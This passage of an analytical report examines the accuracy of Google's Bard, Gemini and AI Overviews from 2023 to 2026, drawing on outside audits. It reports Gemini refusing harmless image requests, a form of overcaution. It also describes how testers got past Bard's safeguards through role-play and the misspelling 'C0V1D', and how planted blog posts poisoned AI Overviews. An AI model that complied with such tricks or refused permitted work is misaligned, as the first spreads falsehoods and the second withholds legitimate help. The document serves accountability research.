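| None | There was too little information to evaluate the statement, or it was not meant as a fact | "It opened in 1913" stays plain and looks harmless |

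Neither green nor orange therefore established whether a statement was true. Orange could mean that Search had found a page contradicting Bard, which gave the user good reason to doubt the statement. It could also mean that Search had found nothing, in which case the statement might be a correct fact about an obscure subject.

"Similar" is also a looser standard than "supported", as Rashkin and colleagues had defined it. A similarity check might miss a true statement that a reader has to work out from the page, like George Harrison's age in their example. It might well have passed Bard's claim about the Webb telescope, because the wording of NASA's own headline was so close. Google's help page doesn't explain how similar two statements had to be.

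Readers also couldn't use the links to trace where Bard's statements came from. Google told Search Engine Roundtable that Search had found the links afterwards, and that they did not imply Bard had used those pages (*Google Search Can Now Check Bard's Answers*, 2023). Metzler and colleagues had warned in 2021 about systems that write first and look for citations later. A green link was still useful because it showed that somebody on the web had written something similar.

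The check could still work well. Platformer's *How Google taught AI to doubt itself* describes asking Bard about the history of the band Radiohead. Many sentences turned green, and these matched what the writer already knew. The check flagged the sentence that credited the band with six Grammy Awards and nine Brit Awards, although Radiohead had never won a Brit. Because the colour covered the whole sentence, the user still had to work out which award was wrong.

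Krawczyk told Platformer that Google "may have created the first language model that admits it has made a mistake". LaMDA's research loop had gone further in one respect, since it ran before the user saw a reply, whereas Bard showed its reply first and coloured the text if the user asked.

Krawczyk said Bard didn't run the check on every reply because people use it for many things that don't need checking, such as poems and emails. That explains why Google wouldn't check everything, but not why users had to request the check for factual replies. Bard could already recognise questions that needed code, so recognising ones that needed facts should have been feasible. Google may have been moving towards automatic checks of factual replies, as Techlicious found that Bard sometimes ran the check without a request and sometimes waited for a click. This inconsistency meant that a reader who saw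 no colours couldn't easily tell whether Bard had checked the reply and found nothing to highlight, or hadn't checked it.

In *New Analysis of Generative AI Chatbots Shows Signs of Improvement*, Common Sense Media later cautioned that features like double-check can make a chatbot more transparent, but the output is not always accurate. It added that chatbots may be creating a false sense of security, particularly among young people. Google's current help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, describes links to sources and related content but no longer mentions the colours.

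### What outside tests measured

The best-known outside test of Bard came about two weeks after its launch. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew up 100 false and potentially harmful narratives on nine themes, including vaccines, climate change, antisemitism and the war in Ukraine. Researchers tried different prompts for up to 15 minutes on each. They recorded a fail if Bard wrote the false content with no disclaimer, a mixed result if it added one, and a pass if it never wrote the content. The group's *Misinformation on Bard, Google's new AI chat* (2023) reports 78 fails, 18 mixed results and 4 passes.

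Bard failed on all ten climate narratives and 19 of 20 conspiracy theories, but on only five of the ten narratives about vaccines and five of the ten about racism. It produced a 227-word monologue denying the Holocaust that included an invented detail about an actress in a photograph.

The figure of 78 out of 100 mainly reflects how often a determined person could get Bard to write propaganda, not the share of its answers that were false. When the researchers asked simple questions about these subjects, Bard usually refused or disagreed. It failed when they asked it to play a character, or to write in the style of a Facebook user who wanted to convince people that Ukraine's president had misused aid money. Spelling Covid-19 as "C0V1D" also got past its protections. The result depends on how well a model refuses requests and how easily users can trick it, so a model that correctly answers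 questions about the Holocaust could still write a monologue denying it.

The result also depends on the time allowed for each narrative, because more time lets a researcher try more prompts. Suppose a researcher tries 15 prompts on one narrative and each has a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. A chatbot that refused nine requests in ten could therefore fail on about 79 of 100 narratives. The Center didn't report how many prompts each narrative took, so Bard's refusal rate could have been much higher or lower than 90%.

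The result still matters because Pichai had promised a high bar for safety as well as groundedness, and a person who wants to spread a falsehood needs only one prompt that works. But the test provides little evidence of how accurately Bard answered sincere questions, and other public evidence on this was limited. Liedtke (2023), in *Google’s AI-powered Bard is put to the test*, found a mixture of excellent answers and errors in Bard's first week. Fortune asked Bard basic questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and found several mistakes. These tests come closer to measuring accuracy, but they were too small and informal to give an error rate.

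### Whether a warning is enough

Debbie Weinstein, who ran Google in the UK, told the BBC in July 2023 that Bard was "not really the place that you go to search for specific information", and recommended checking its answers with Google's search engine. Prakash (2023), in *Google U.K. boss says you can’t trust its chatbot Bard*, pointed out that Bard's homepage mentioned its limitations but not that advice. Microsoft's *Google Bard* records that by February 2024 the homepage carried a notice that Bard might display inaccurate information, including about people, "so double-check its responses".

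Relying on such warnings can reasonably be defended. Pichai said in April 2023 that nobody in the field had solved hallucination, so Google could avoid false answers entirely only by releasing nothing. Many people wanted help with emails, lesson ideas and code, where they could judge the result themselves. Google had also been unusually frank for a company launching a product, disclosing Bard's mistake with the houseplant in its own announcement. An adult who reads these disclosures and still relies on Bard for a medicine's dose bears some responsibility.

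But a notice that applies equally to every reply doesn't help users find the false ones. If 2 of 20 answers are wrong, the user has to check all 20 and might as well have started with Search. Platformer's writer found chatbots mostly useless for research for this reason. Rabiej's rule was not to trust a language model's output unless he could verify it independently, which is sensible for a product manager but demanding for a student on a deadline.

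Google's name makes the problem worse. Weinstein acknowledged that people "count on Google for accurate information", and a line of small print has to counteract a habit that Google spent decades building. Microsoft noted on the same page that warnings can also backfire, and recommended testing them with a system's actual users. A warning might backfire if people see that the company is being careful and assume it has dealt with the worst errors.

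Margaret Mitchell, former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, called the experiment label "a PR trick" that lets large companies reach millions of people without being accountable if something goes wrong. Google's later terms give her some support. *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* says that the chatbot's replies do not represent Google's views and "should not be attributed to Google".

The disclaimer was probably enough for drafting and brainstorming, but it was not enough for factual questions, because Google knew people would ask them and the warning left users to do nearly all the checking. The refusals on medical questions and the coloured highlights were better remedies because they dealt with particular answers. Google could strengthen the case for disclaimers by publishing how often people who asked factual questions checked the reply.

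### Extensions and personal data

The September 2023 update also connected Bard to other Google products through extensions. The extensions for Maps, YouTube, hotels and flights were on by default, but users had to enable access to their Gmail, Docs and Drive. Someone planning a trip to the Grand Canyon could ask Bard to find dates that suited everyone from an email thread, then look up flights and directions in the same conversation.

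When Bard searches a user's private collection, such as their email, it fails in ways that are hard to spot. Platformer's writer asked for his oldest email with a friend he had been writing to for 20 years, and Bard returned one from 2021. Asked which messages needed a prompt reply, it picked out an advertisement for printer ink. Google warns that Bard can make up responses from connected apps or rely on an older email when a more recent one exists. In the second case, the cited email would fully support the answer, but the answer could still give someone the wrong date for a flight.

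Double-check didn't work on replies that used extensions, so Bard had its weakest safeguards on the questions where users were most likely to act on the answer. Search can't confirm the date of a dinner discussed only in private emails, for example, so the user had to open the emails to check it.

Pinsky promised that human reviewers would not see content from Gmail, Docs and Drive, and that Google would not use it to train Bard's model or show advertisements in Bard. On 16 October 2026, Google added a note to the same post saying that if users turn on newer features that connect these apps to other Google services, Google will process the data to personalise those services. Depending on the user's settings, it can also use some of that data to train generative models, and people may review it in limited circumstances.

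### The new name and the false images

Google brought Gemini Pro, one of its new family of models, into Bard in December 2023. In release notes copied in Metaverse Imagen's *Bard is now Gemini*, it promised improvements in understanding, summarising, reasoning, brainstorming, writing and planning, but not in factual accuracy. Google renamed the chatbot Gemini on 8 February 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024). The name "Bard" had suggested a storyteller, but Google began to present Gemini as an assistant, and on Android phones it could replace Google Assistant.

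Within weeks of being renamed Gemini, the chatbot drew criticism for its image generator, which used a separate Google model, Imagen 2. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users had asked for historical scenes and received images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that some complained Gemini refused to create images of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

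Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, traced the failure to two faults. Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, including violent pictures and a tendency to show people of only one ethnicity. First, this tuning didn't distinguish requests where showing a range of people makes sense, such as football players, from requests bound by historical fact, such as German soldiers in 1943. Second, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

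The first fault was that an attempt to make pictures fair had made them inaccurate. LaMDA's groundedness scores had shown that safety training doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but its crowdworkers had judged each reply in the context of its conversation. With the pictures, by Raghavan's account, Google had encouraged one property in general and failed to account for requests where it was wrong. Testing a short list of historical prompts before the launch would probably have revealed this.

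The refusals were a different kind of failure, in which Bard declined to answer even though doing so protected nobody. Manyika and Hsiao later pointed out that such mistakes can make the chatbot look biased, for example if it answers a question about one side of an issue but declines the same question about the other.

Raghavan, still in charge of Search, promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but he did not promise that Gemini would stop producing inaccurate or embarrassing results. He called Gemini a tool for creativity and productivity that might be unreliable on current events and contested subjects. For those, he recommended Google Search, "where separate systems surface fresh, high-quality information". A year earlier, Pichai had promised "fresh, high-quality responses" from Bard. When Raghavan made his recommendation, Google had been testing generated summaries in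 Search for nine months.

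## Generated answers inside Google Search, May 2023 to 2026

### From sign-up to default

In May 2023, less than two months after opening Bard, Google announced the Search Generative Experience (SGE), a trial of generated answers in Search itself. People had to sign up through Search Labs, Google's programme for early experiments, and at first it was available only in the United States and in English. Google's example question was whether Bryce Canyon or Arches would be better for a family with a dog and children under three. SGE would put a generated "snapshot" on the results page, with links and suggested follow-up questions. In *Supercharging Search with generative AI*, Google promised to hold the models to "Search's high bar for quality", to limit the types of query that got a snapshot, and to show users which pages supported it.

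Google first extended sign-up to American teenagers aged 13 to 17, as it announced in *How we're responsibly expanding access to generative AI in Search*. In March 2024 it began testing generated answers on some people who had not signed up, according to MarTech's *Google rolls out AI Overviews for more complex searches*. On 14 May, Liz Reid, a vice president of Search, announced in *Generative AI in Search* (2024) that everyone in the United States would get them, whether or not they had signed up, under the new name AI Overviews. She expected them to reach more than a billion people by the end of the year.

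Her headline ended with "Let Google do the searching for you". Fourteen months earlier, Bard's product lead had told colleagues that "Bard is not search".

Google's help page in June 2024 still called generative AI "experimental", but users could no longer turn off AI Overviews, which the page described as a core feature of Search. Leaving the Labs experiment didn't remove all of them. The only alternative was a new "Web" filter, which showed only text links. Users had to select it after each search, by which time they might already have read the generated answer.

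When people asked why they couldn't disable AI Overviews, Google began its reply, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews FAQs Including Why You Can't Disable AI Overviews*, by saying that it had tested the feature extensively in Labs. But Labs users had volunteered, so their reactions are weak evidence about people who never wanted generated answers. Bard, which Google called an experiment, had also been something people chose to join.

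9to5Google (2024) reported that Google seemed to show AI Overviews less often at launch than it had shown SGE's answers a year earlier.

Google launched AI Mode in March 2025, again as an opt-in experiment, and at first only for paying subscribers. It said its "power users" wanted generated answers to more of their searches. AI Mode later became a tab beside Images, Videos and Shopping, so people could still ignore it. In January 2026, Google's *Just ask anything* announced that users could type a follow-up question into an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode. AI Mode was still optional, but people could now enter it from AI Overviews, which they couldn't turn off.

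### When Google shows a summary

Google has published several accounts of how these features work, which are useful but partly public relations. One of them, *How AI Overviews in Search Work*, became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case over Search. Its cover sheet lists approvals from executives, communications staff and a lawyer. According to a note, most of the text came from an earlier document on SGE and from statements to the press. The accounts state Google's goals clearly but are much vaguer about how its software enforces them.

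According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), a summary should appear only if it adds something to the ordinary results and Google's systems have "high confidence in the quality" of the answer. Otherwise the user just gets links. Withholding an answer is therefore less of a problem in Search than in a chatbot, because the results page is still useful without a summary.

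Google doesn't publish its thresholds for showing AI Overviews, so outsiders have to measure how often they appear. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending American queries over 40 days from 13 March 2026, each from a browser with no search history. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest, and it was markedly lower for political queries.

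Those three figures imply that only about 8% of the queries were questions, since 0.08 × 64.7 + 0.92 × 9.5 is roughly 13.9. Someone who types whole questions will therefore see summaries far more often than 13.7% of the time. Xu and colleagues point out that less experienced searchers may be more exposed for this reason.

### How the model uses web pages

Once Google decides to answer, a version of its Gemini model customised for Search works with the ranking systems that order ordinary results and with the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. AI Mode runs several searches at once, which Google calls "query fan-out". *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes the result as one response with supporting links. Running more searches makes finding a useful page more likely, but each search can also bring in a bad page.

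Google wrote in the explainer that it built AI Overviews to "only surface information that is backed up by top web results". That is a strong promise, because the methods Google describes are mostly forms of training, which makes unsupported sentences rarer but doesn't rule them out. Google trained SGE's models to find web results that corroborate what they write, and used human raters' scores of the output as further training data. For AI Mode, it added reinforcement learning that rewards the model for statements that are likely to be accurate and that the retrieved material supports. Xu and colleagues could not find support on the cited pages for 11% of the claims they checked.

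The phrase "top web results" is also imprecise. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. Cited domains were, on average, more credible than those on the first page. If AI Overviews run extra searches in the background, as AI Mode does, that could explain why the domains differ. A user who checks a summary against the results below it may be looking at different pages from those Google relied on.

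It is also unclear when Google attaches the links. *An overview of SGE* (Venkatachary, 2023) describes identifying results that "corroborate the information presented in the output". This could mean that the model writes a statement and the system then looks for a page to match it, the approach that Metzler and colleagues had warned against. If the links are instead the pages the model used while writing, a reader can use them to trace how an error arose.

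Venkatachary also reports that Google deliberately made SGE less conversational. Google trained it to avoid the first person and to have no personality. Google had found that models made more mistakes when allowed to write fluid, human-sounding answers, and that human evaluators trusted such answers more and caught fewer of their errors. Google gave no figures for either finding. This reversed its approach to LaMDA, which it had scored partly on how interesting its answers were and had introduced to the public by having it speak as Pluto. By January 2026 Google was advertising how naturally Search "flows" into conversation, though a model can answer follow-up questions without being chatty.

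### Health, money and news

Google applies a stricter standard to what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics, which include health, finance and civic information. For these, it places more weight on reliable sources and often advises users to consult an expert. If a query suggested that someone was at risk of self-harm, the page was supposed to show a trusted hotline instead of an SGE answer.

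Google has loosened its rule for news. In May 2024 it aimed not to show AI Overviews for "hard news topics", but by March 2025 it said only that they "may not appear" for current events. In August 2026, *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026) reported that Top Stories, Google's selection of news articles, was appearing inside AI Overviews.

A man in Toronto encountered a related problem in late 2025, when he asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a *New York Times* article republished by the *Miami Herald*, the AI Overview stated that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death. The man noticed the contradiction because the ordinary results were still on the page, with a *Daily Mail* headline about the death directly below the overview. Venkatachary had listed contradictions of this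 kind among SGE's known limitations.

### Reading first, writing second

AI Overviews start with a search. LaMDA searched only after writing a first draft, and Bard at launch mostly left searching to the user. The table shows how each system might handle a question about the Harbour Museum, a fictional museum that opened in 1931.

| | LaMDA | Bard at launch | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | The model drafts an answer | The model writes the answer | The system finds pages about the museum |
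| Next step | The model searches for evidence and revises its draft | The user can click "Google it" | The model writes an answer from the pages |
| Links | Pages found while checking the draft | Few, mostly for long quotations | Pages that Google presents as support |
| How "1913" could reach the user | The model drafts "1913" and the search fails to correct it | The model guesses and the user doesn't check | A blog has swapped the digits |

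Starting with web pages should prevent many invented facts, because the model has something to copy from, but it also makes the answer depend heavily on which pages the search finds. LaMDA had this weakness too, since its crowdworkers taught it to change a draft to match its search results, even if the draft was right. But in AI Overviews, Google made reliance on pages the main design principle.

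### A joke taken as advice

Soon after the launch in May 2024, people began sharing screenshots of bizarre AI Overviews. In the most famous, Google recommended glue to stop the cheese sliding off a pizza, an idea that came from a sarcastic forum post. *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search* (Willison, 2024) blamed such answers on Reddit jokes and articles in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, and called gullibility "a fundamental trait of all LLMs".

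In one sense the system had worked as Google intended, because it found a page that addressed the question and gave an answer that matched the page. But matching the source had come at the expense of common sense. A chatbot without web access might well have done better, because its training text would include thousands of pizza recipes and hardly any with glue.

Reid explained the errors in a Google blog post at the end of May, *AI Overviews*. She wrote that AI Overviews generally don't "hallucinate" as other products might, and that mistakes usually come from misreading a query, misreading a web page, or a lack of good information. That distinction is fair if a hallucination is a statement without a source, but it doesn't help someone who follows a wrong answer, such as the advice to put glue on pizza. Reid also pointed out that many of the screenshots were fake, including some that seemed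 to give dangerous advice about smoking during pregnancy.

By then Google had made more than a dozen technical changes. It limited the use of forum posts and other user-written content in answers that could give misleading advice, included less satire, and stopped showing summaries for some types of query where they had not helped. These fixes remove risky sources and questions but don't make the model better at recognising a joke, so a joke on an ordinary website could still appear in a summary.

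Google evidently kept some forum content in AI Overviews. In an analysis by the start-up Oumi, reported in April 2026, Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sources. Removing forums entirely would have been a mistake, because they contain first-hand experience that is hard to find elsewhere.

To reassure readers about accuracy, Reid wrote that Google's tests had found AI Overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, the passages that Google quotes from web pages above its ordinary results, but she gave no figure for either. She also wrote that Google had found a violation of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. Those policies prohibit harmful and obscene answers, among others, but an error such as a wrong date for a museum doesn't violate them, so the figure is almost no help in judging how often the summaries were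 wrong.

### Questions with no serious answer

Another notorious query was "How many rocks should I eat?" Serious websites don't discuss this, but a company that makes geological software had republished a satirical article about it on its own site. Google's system found this page, one of the only ones on the subject, on what looked like a geologist's website, and summarised it faithfully.

Google calls this a "data void", a subject on which the web has little good material. Ranking systems put the best available page at the top, but in a data void that page may be terrible. The right response is to show no summary. Venkatachary had written seven months earlier that SGE aimed not to answer in such cases, but this protection failed in practice.

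Reid defended Google by saying that practically nobody had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread. This makes that error unimportant, but Google receives billions of queries a day, and she acknowledged that many were new. Summaries also have the fewest good pages to draw on when a question is unusual. If an answer about a rare illness or a small local charity were based on one poor page, it would look much like any other answer.

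### Planted pages

Someone who understands data voids can fill one on purpose. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC technology podcast, published a blog post ranking the ten best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and invented a South Dakota championship. A day later he searched Google for the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists, and it named him first, citing his fictional victory. Lily Ray of the marketing agency Amsive had argued that people could get themselves presented as world experts in the same way, by writing a blog post that says they are.

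Google spokesperson Ned Adriance replied that the company's systems block the overwhelming majority of spam and that most such examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". That is a reasonable response to the hot dog example, but a poor one to a fraud case that became public in August 2026.

The FBI alleges that a man in Oregon and an accomplice took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women in four states. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports that he met women through dating apps, posed as an injured American football player for the San Francisco 49ers, and persuaded them to put money into fake investments. He had made the same claim about the 49ers on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn. When some of the women became suspicious and looked him up, investigators say, search engines and AI "occasionally" confirmed that he played for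 the team. He also posted a screenshot of an AI Overview that called him a 49ers wide receiver.

Looking up a man from a dating app is a realistic search, and these women were checking, as Google recommends. A list of links would have shown them that the claim came from the man's own profiles. A summary can turn "he says he plays for the 49ers" into "he plays for the 49ers", which makes his claim look like independent confirmation. It could also make his posts on three sites look like three separate sources.

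Unlike Germain, the man may not have been trying to fool Google. Dupré's headline uses the word "poisoned", but the court document blames his false social media posts, which could have deceived people directly. The document doesn't specify how many of the women saw an AI Overview.

Google could require several independent sources before showing a summary. That would have stopped Germain, and probably the false football career too. But it would also suppress many correct answers, because the only good source for a small museum's opening year may be the museum itself. A less drastic remedy would be to name the source in the sentence, such as "according to his Instagram profile", whenever a claim about a person comes only from that person.

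### Children and schools

In December 2024, Google still limited AI Overviews to users over 18 in listed countries. By June 2026, its help page said they were available to "all users" in the listed countries. A 15-year-old, who would earlier have had to sign up for generated answers, now got them automatically.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, rated AI Overviews and AI Mode an "Unacceptable Risk" for children. Researchers set up accounts for users aged 11 and 15, switched on SafeSearch (Google's filter for explicit content), and ran more than 2,600 searches. They then reviewed over 2,100 generated responses (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards*).

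The researchers found that AI Overviews consistently did students' homework for them. Some answers contained false or invented information, and others explained how to make deepfakes. Google's AI also often responded badly to prompts about a mental health crisis, in one case giving the number of an outdated hotline. Common Sense Media's main objection in *How to Help Kids Stay Safe with Google's AI Search* (2026) was that families can't turn the answers off.

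Google replied that many of the prompts were "ambiguous and contrived" and did not reflect how people normally use Search. This is a fair objection to using the findings as a failure rate, as it was with the campaigners' misinformation test of Bard, but it is weaker against the individual findings. An 11-year-old in distress may well type something ambiguous, and pasting in a homework question is not contrived. The hotline finding is the most serious because Google had designed SGE to skip the generated answer in a crisis and show a number it trusted.

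In November 2026 Google conceded part of the point about homework, promising that AI Overviews and AI Mode in schools would guide students through problems step by step, so that they "don't get quick answers to schoolwork". It made the promise during a dispute over whether schools could have Search without AI. The *New York Times* had reported that schools would lose access to Google Search if they blocked the AI features. Google said it was offering "more choice, not less", but Tangermann (2026), in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*, pointed out that schools could not get the choice they had asked for.

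The Los Angeles school district used another company's filter to block AI Overviews, citing concerns about privacy and accuracy, according to Bonggolto (2026) in *LAUSD blocks Google AI Overviews for students over privacy and accuracy concerns*.

### Conspiracy theories and the wording of a search

Three researchers in Australia, Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam, tested how much an answer depends on the way someone asks (*Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, 2026). For a week in January 2026 they collected the first page of Google's results on "chemtrails", the belief that aircraft trails are part of a secret programme to modify the weather or climate, and the "15-minute city", a planning idea that some people believe is a plot to monitor and control residents. For each subject they used neutral searches and ones a believer might type, such as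 "15 minute city segregation".

The summaries generally rejected the conspiracy theories, even when the search suggested that the user believed them, but often did little more than call them misinformation. Google handled chemtrails better than 15-minute cities, where 12.5% of AI Overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Critics have been debunking the chemtrails theory since the 1990s, and Google demoted problematic results about it after researchers complained in 2015. The theory about 15-minute cities is newer, so there may be less good material that answers it directly, which would make this a milder version of the rocks problem.

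Deciding what counts as false balance takes judgement. In the researchers' own example, the summary says that critics focus on "the control aspect" of smart cities, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". Some readers would call this an accurate description of what critics think. The ranked results for the believers' searches also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. But a reader can see that a video comes from a stranger on YouTube, whereas the summary appears in Google's own neutral voice.

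Google's spokesperson said that AI Overviews, like traditional search, "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". This explains the pattern fairly well, because matching the user's words helps to find pages but can make a written answer agree with what the user already suspects. Google had described this weakness itself in March 2025, when it warned that AI Mode might give different answers to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?"

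### Search in December 2026

Google now advertises "Google Search, reimagined with AI". iPhone in Canada's *Google Search Gets Its Biggest AI Upgrade in 25 Years* (2026) reports that AI Overviews reach 2.5 billion people and AI Mode has more than a billion monthly users. The AI Overviews figure measures exposure more than popularity, because the summaries appear whether or not people want them. Google did not introduce its AI answers in France until 22 July 2026, and L'Internaute's *AI Overviews* (2026) soon advised readers to disable them.

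Gemini 4 Hydrogen has been the default model in AI Mode since 12 November. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* that Google also uses it for the hardest questions in AI Overviews, which suggests that easier ones go to another model. The change came two days into a core update, a broad revision of how Google ranks pages. Anyone comparing October's answers with December's will therefore struggle to tell whether a difference comes from the model or from the pages it was given.

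This year Google is giving website owners a way to keep their pages out of its AI search features. *Google Lets You Opt Out Of AI Training For Google Search History* (Schwartz, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a new setting for people who don't want Google to train AI on their search history. Neither control lets users switch off AI Overviews. Google's alternative is still the Web filter, which users have to apply to each search.

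Google's warnings have become blunter. In *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google states that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to check important information in more than one place and to ask the same question in several ways. In 2023, Google could tell anyone who doubted Bard to use Search. AI Overviews appear in Search itself, so people who doubt one have to open the links and compare the pages themselves.

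## How accurate the answers are, measured in 2025 and 2026

Three groups of researchers audited AI Overviews between October 2025 and September 2026. The start-up Oumi compared the summaries with known correct answers and with the sources they link to. A team at Washington University in St. Louis compared them only with the sources, and a team at Northwestern University compared them with the sources and with doctors' marking schemes. The groups found that the sources supported between about 57% and 89% of claims, and much of that gap comes from differences in their methods. None of the three tested AI Mode or the Gemini chatbot.

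### Oumi's test for the *New York Times*

The *New York Times* asked Oumi, which sells tools for building AI models, to test AI Overviews. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with known answers. OpenAI's *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced the set. Oumi ran the questions through Google in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded to Gemini 3.

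Software opened each search in a browser, expanded the summary, took a screenshot and collected the links. If no summary appeared, it waited a minute and tried again. A language model then compared each answer with the correct one. Oumi calls this model GPT-5 in one part of its account and GPT-4 in another. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the linked sources supported each sentence of the answer.

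The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. But among the correct answers, the share whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%, according to the *New York Times* article in the Miami Herald. Combining the two figures gives the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported:

October 2025: 0.85 × 0.63 ≈ 54%

February 2026: 0.91 × 0.44 ≈ 40%

Oumi's own figure for February is 39%. Google's answers had become more accurate and harder to check at the same time.

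"Fully supported" is a strict standard, because a summary fails if even one sentence is unsupported. In February, the sources supported 67% of individual claims. If a summary made only two claims, each with a 67% chance of support, both would be supported 45% of the time.

The accuracy figure is lenient by comparison because it measures only whether the summary answered Oumi's question correctly, not whether its other facts were right. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes an answer that gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date. That answer would count as correct if the question asked only for his age.

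Some of the errors came from poor sources. Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of his death. None of the three pages linked in the summary settled the year. Marley's daughter had posted photographs of the museum on Facebook without saying when it opened, a travel blog was vague about the date, and Wikipedia gave both 1986 and 1987.

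In other cases, Google found a good page but misread it, a mistake that better ranking of web pages would not have prevented. Asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it linked to the organisation's website, which lists him among 165 members, but answered that there was no record of his induction. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes another case in which Google, asked about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, found the right tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

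### Google's objections

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions that its own researchers selected from SimpleQA and checked. Oumi replied that the choice of set makes little difference, because Gemini models' scores on the two differ by at most about 3%.

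That reply is weaker than it sounds because, although Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found in *SimpleQA Verified* that models score almost the same on both sets on average, this was only because two of their changes cancelled out. They first removed near-duplicates, such as most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and balanced the range of subjects. From the remaining 1,218 questions, they dropped 145 that were ambiguous or had answers on which sources disagreed. They also corrected some answers and accepted a reasonable range for others. These repairs raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4, but removing the easiest questions then lowered it to 55.6.

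Those 145 questions were 12% of the set at that stage, more than the 9% of answers that Oumi marked wrong. The original SimpleQA probably has a lower share of faulty questions, because Haas and colleagues had favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and a good model will usually be marked wrong when the official answer is false. Still, some of Oumi's 9% probably reflects errors in the benchmark rather than in Google's answers. Oumi or Google could find out how much by checking by hand the answers marked wrong, which numbered at most about 390.

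Faulty questions can't easily explain the improvement from 85% to 91%, since Oumi used the same questions both times. They also don't affect the findings about sources, which don't depend on SimpleQA's official answers.

Adriance's other objection is harder to answer. SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be difficult for leading models, so the error rate on them should be higher than on everyday questions such as the capital of France. But every SimpleQA question has a short answer that somebody has already found on the web, while many real searches are vague or concern subjects with no good page, like the question about eating rocks. The error rate in ordinary use could therefore be higher or lower than 9%.

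The Decoder also pointed out that Oumi didn't test whether people would have done better with ordinary search results. Someone who opened the Wikipedia page on the Bob Marley Museum might also have picked 1987.

### Trending searches and their sources

Xu and colleagues at Washington University checked only whether the cited pages supported each summary, which avoided disputes about official answers. They collected 7,583 AI Overviews from 55,393 trending queries. xAI's language model Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning split each summary into single factual claims, about 13 on average, and compared each claim with the full text of the pages the summary cited. It reached verdicts on 98,020 claims.

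| Verdict | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| A page states it clearly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| A page supports it in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at around 10:30 p.m. |
| The pages disagree | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page gives 2023) |
| A page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (it loops around the Moon without entering orbit) |
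| No page mentions it | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS |

Xu and colleagues counted the 10,816 claims (11.0%) in the last three rows as unsupported. They found 2,609 contradictions, about one for every three summaries. Missing support was much more common, but contradictions are more serious because the correct information was on a page that Google had cited.

The 11.0% may be too high because the researchers' software could not read pages on social media and video sites, so it missed any support there. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%. The software also found support for only 48% of claims in the climate category, mostly because weather pages had changed by the time it read them.

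Errors by the judging model probably had less effect. Two people rechecked 100 verdicts, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. The other two verdicts were too generous. But the step that split summaries into facts missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of 100 summaries, and the audit can't show whether those facts had support.

An unsupported claim can still be true, so the 11.0% figure is not an error rate. For example, Coachella tickets may well have been on sale at AXS, even though none of the cited pages mentioned this.

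Xu and colleagues also found that when the same query produced an AI Overview on two different dates, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases. On average, only about 16% of the pages linked in either summary appeared in both. Someone who repeats a search to check an answer may therefore get a different summary with different sources, and auditors can't expect to reproduce a test result exactly.

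### Health questions and doctors' marking schemes

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) is a Northwestern University audit of Google's health answers. Over three days in September 2026, the researchers sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic conversations about health. AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions.

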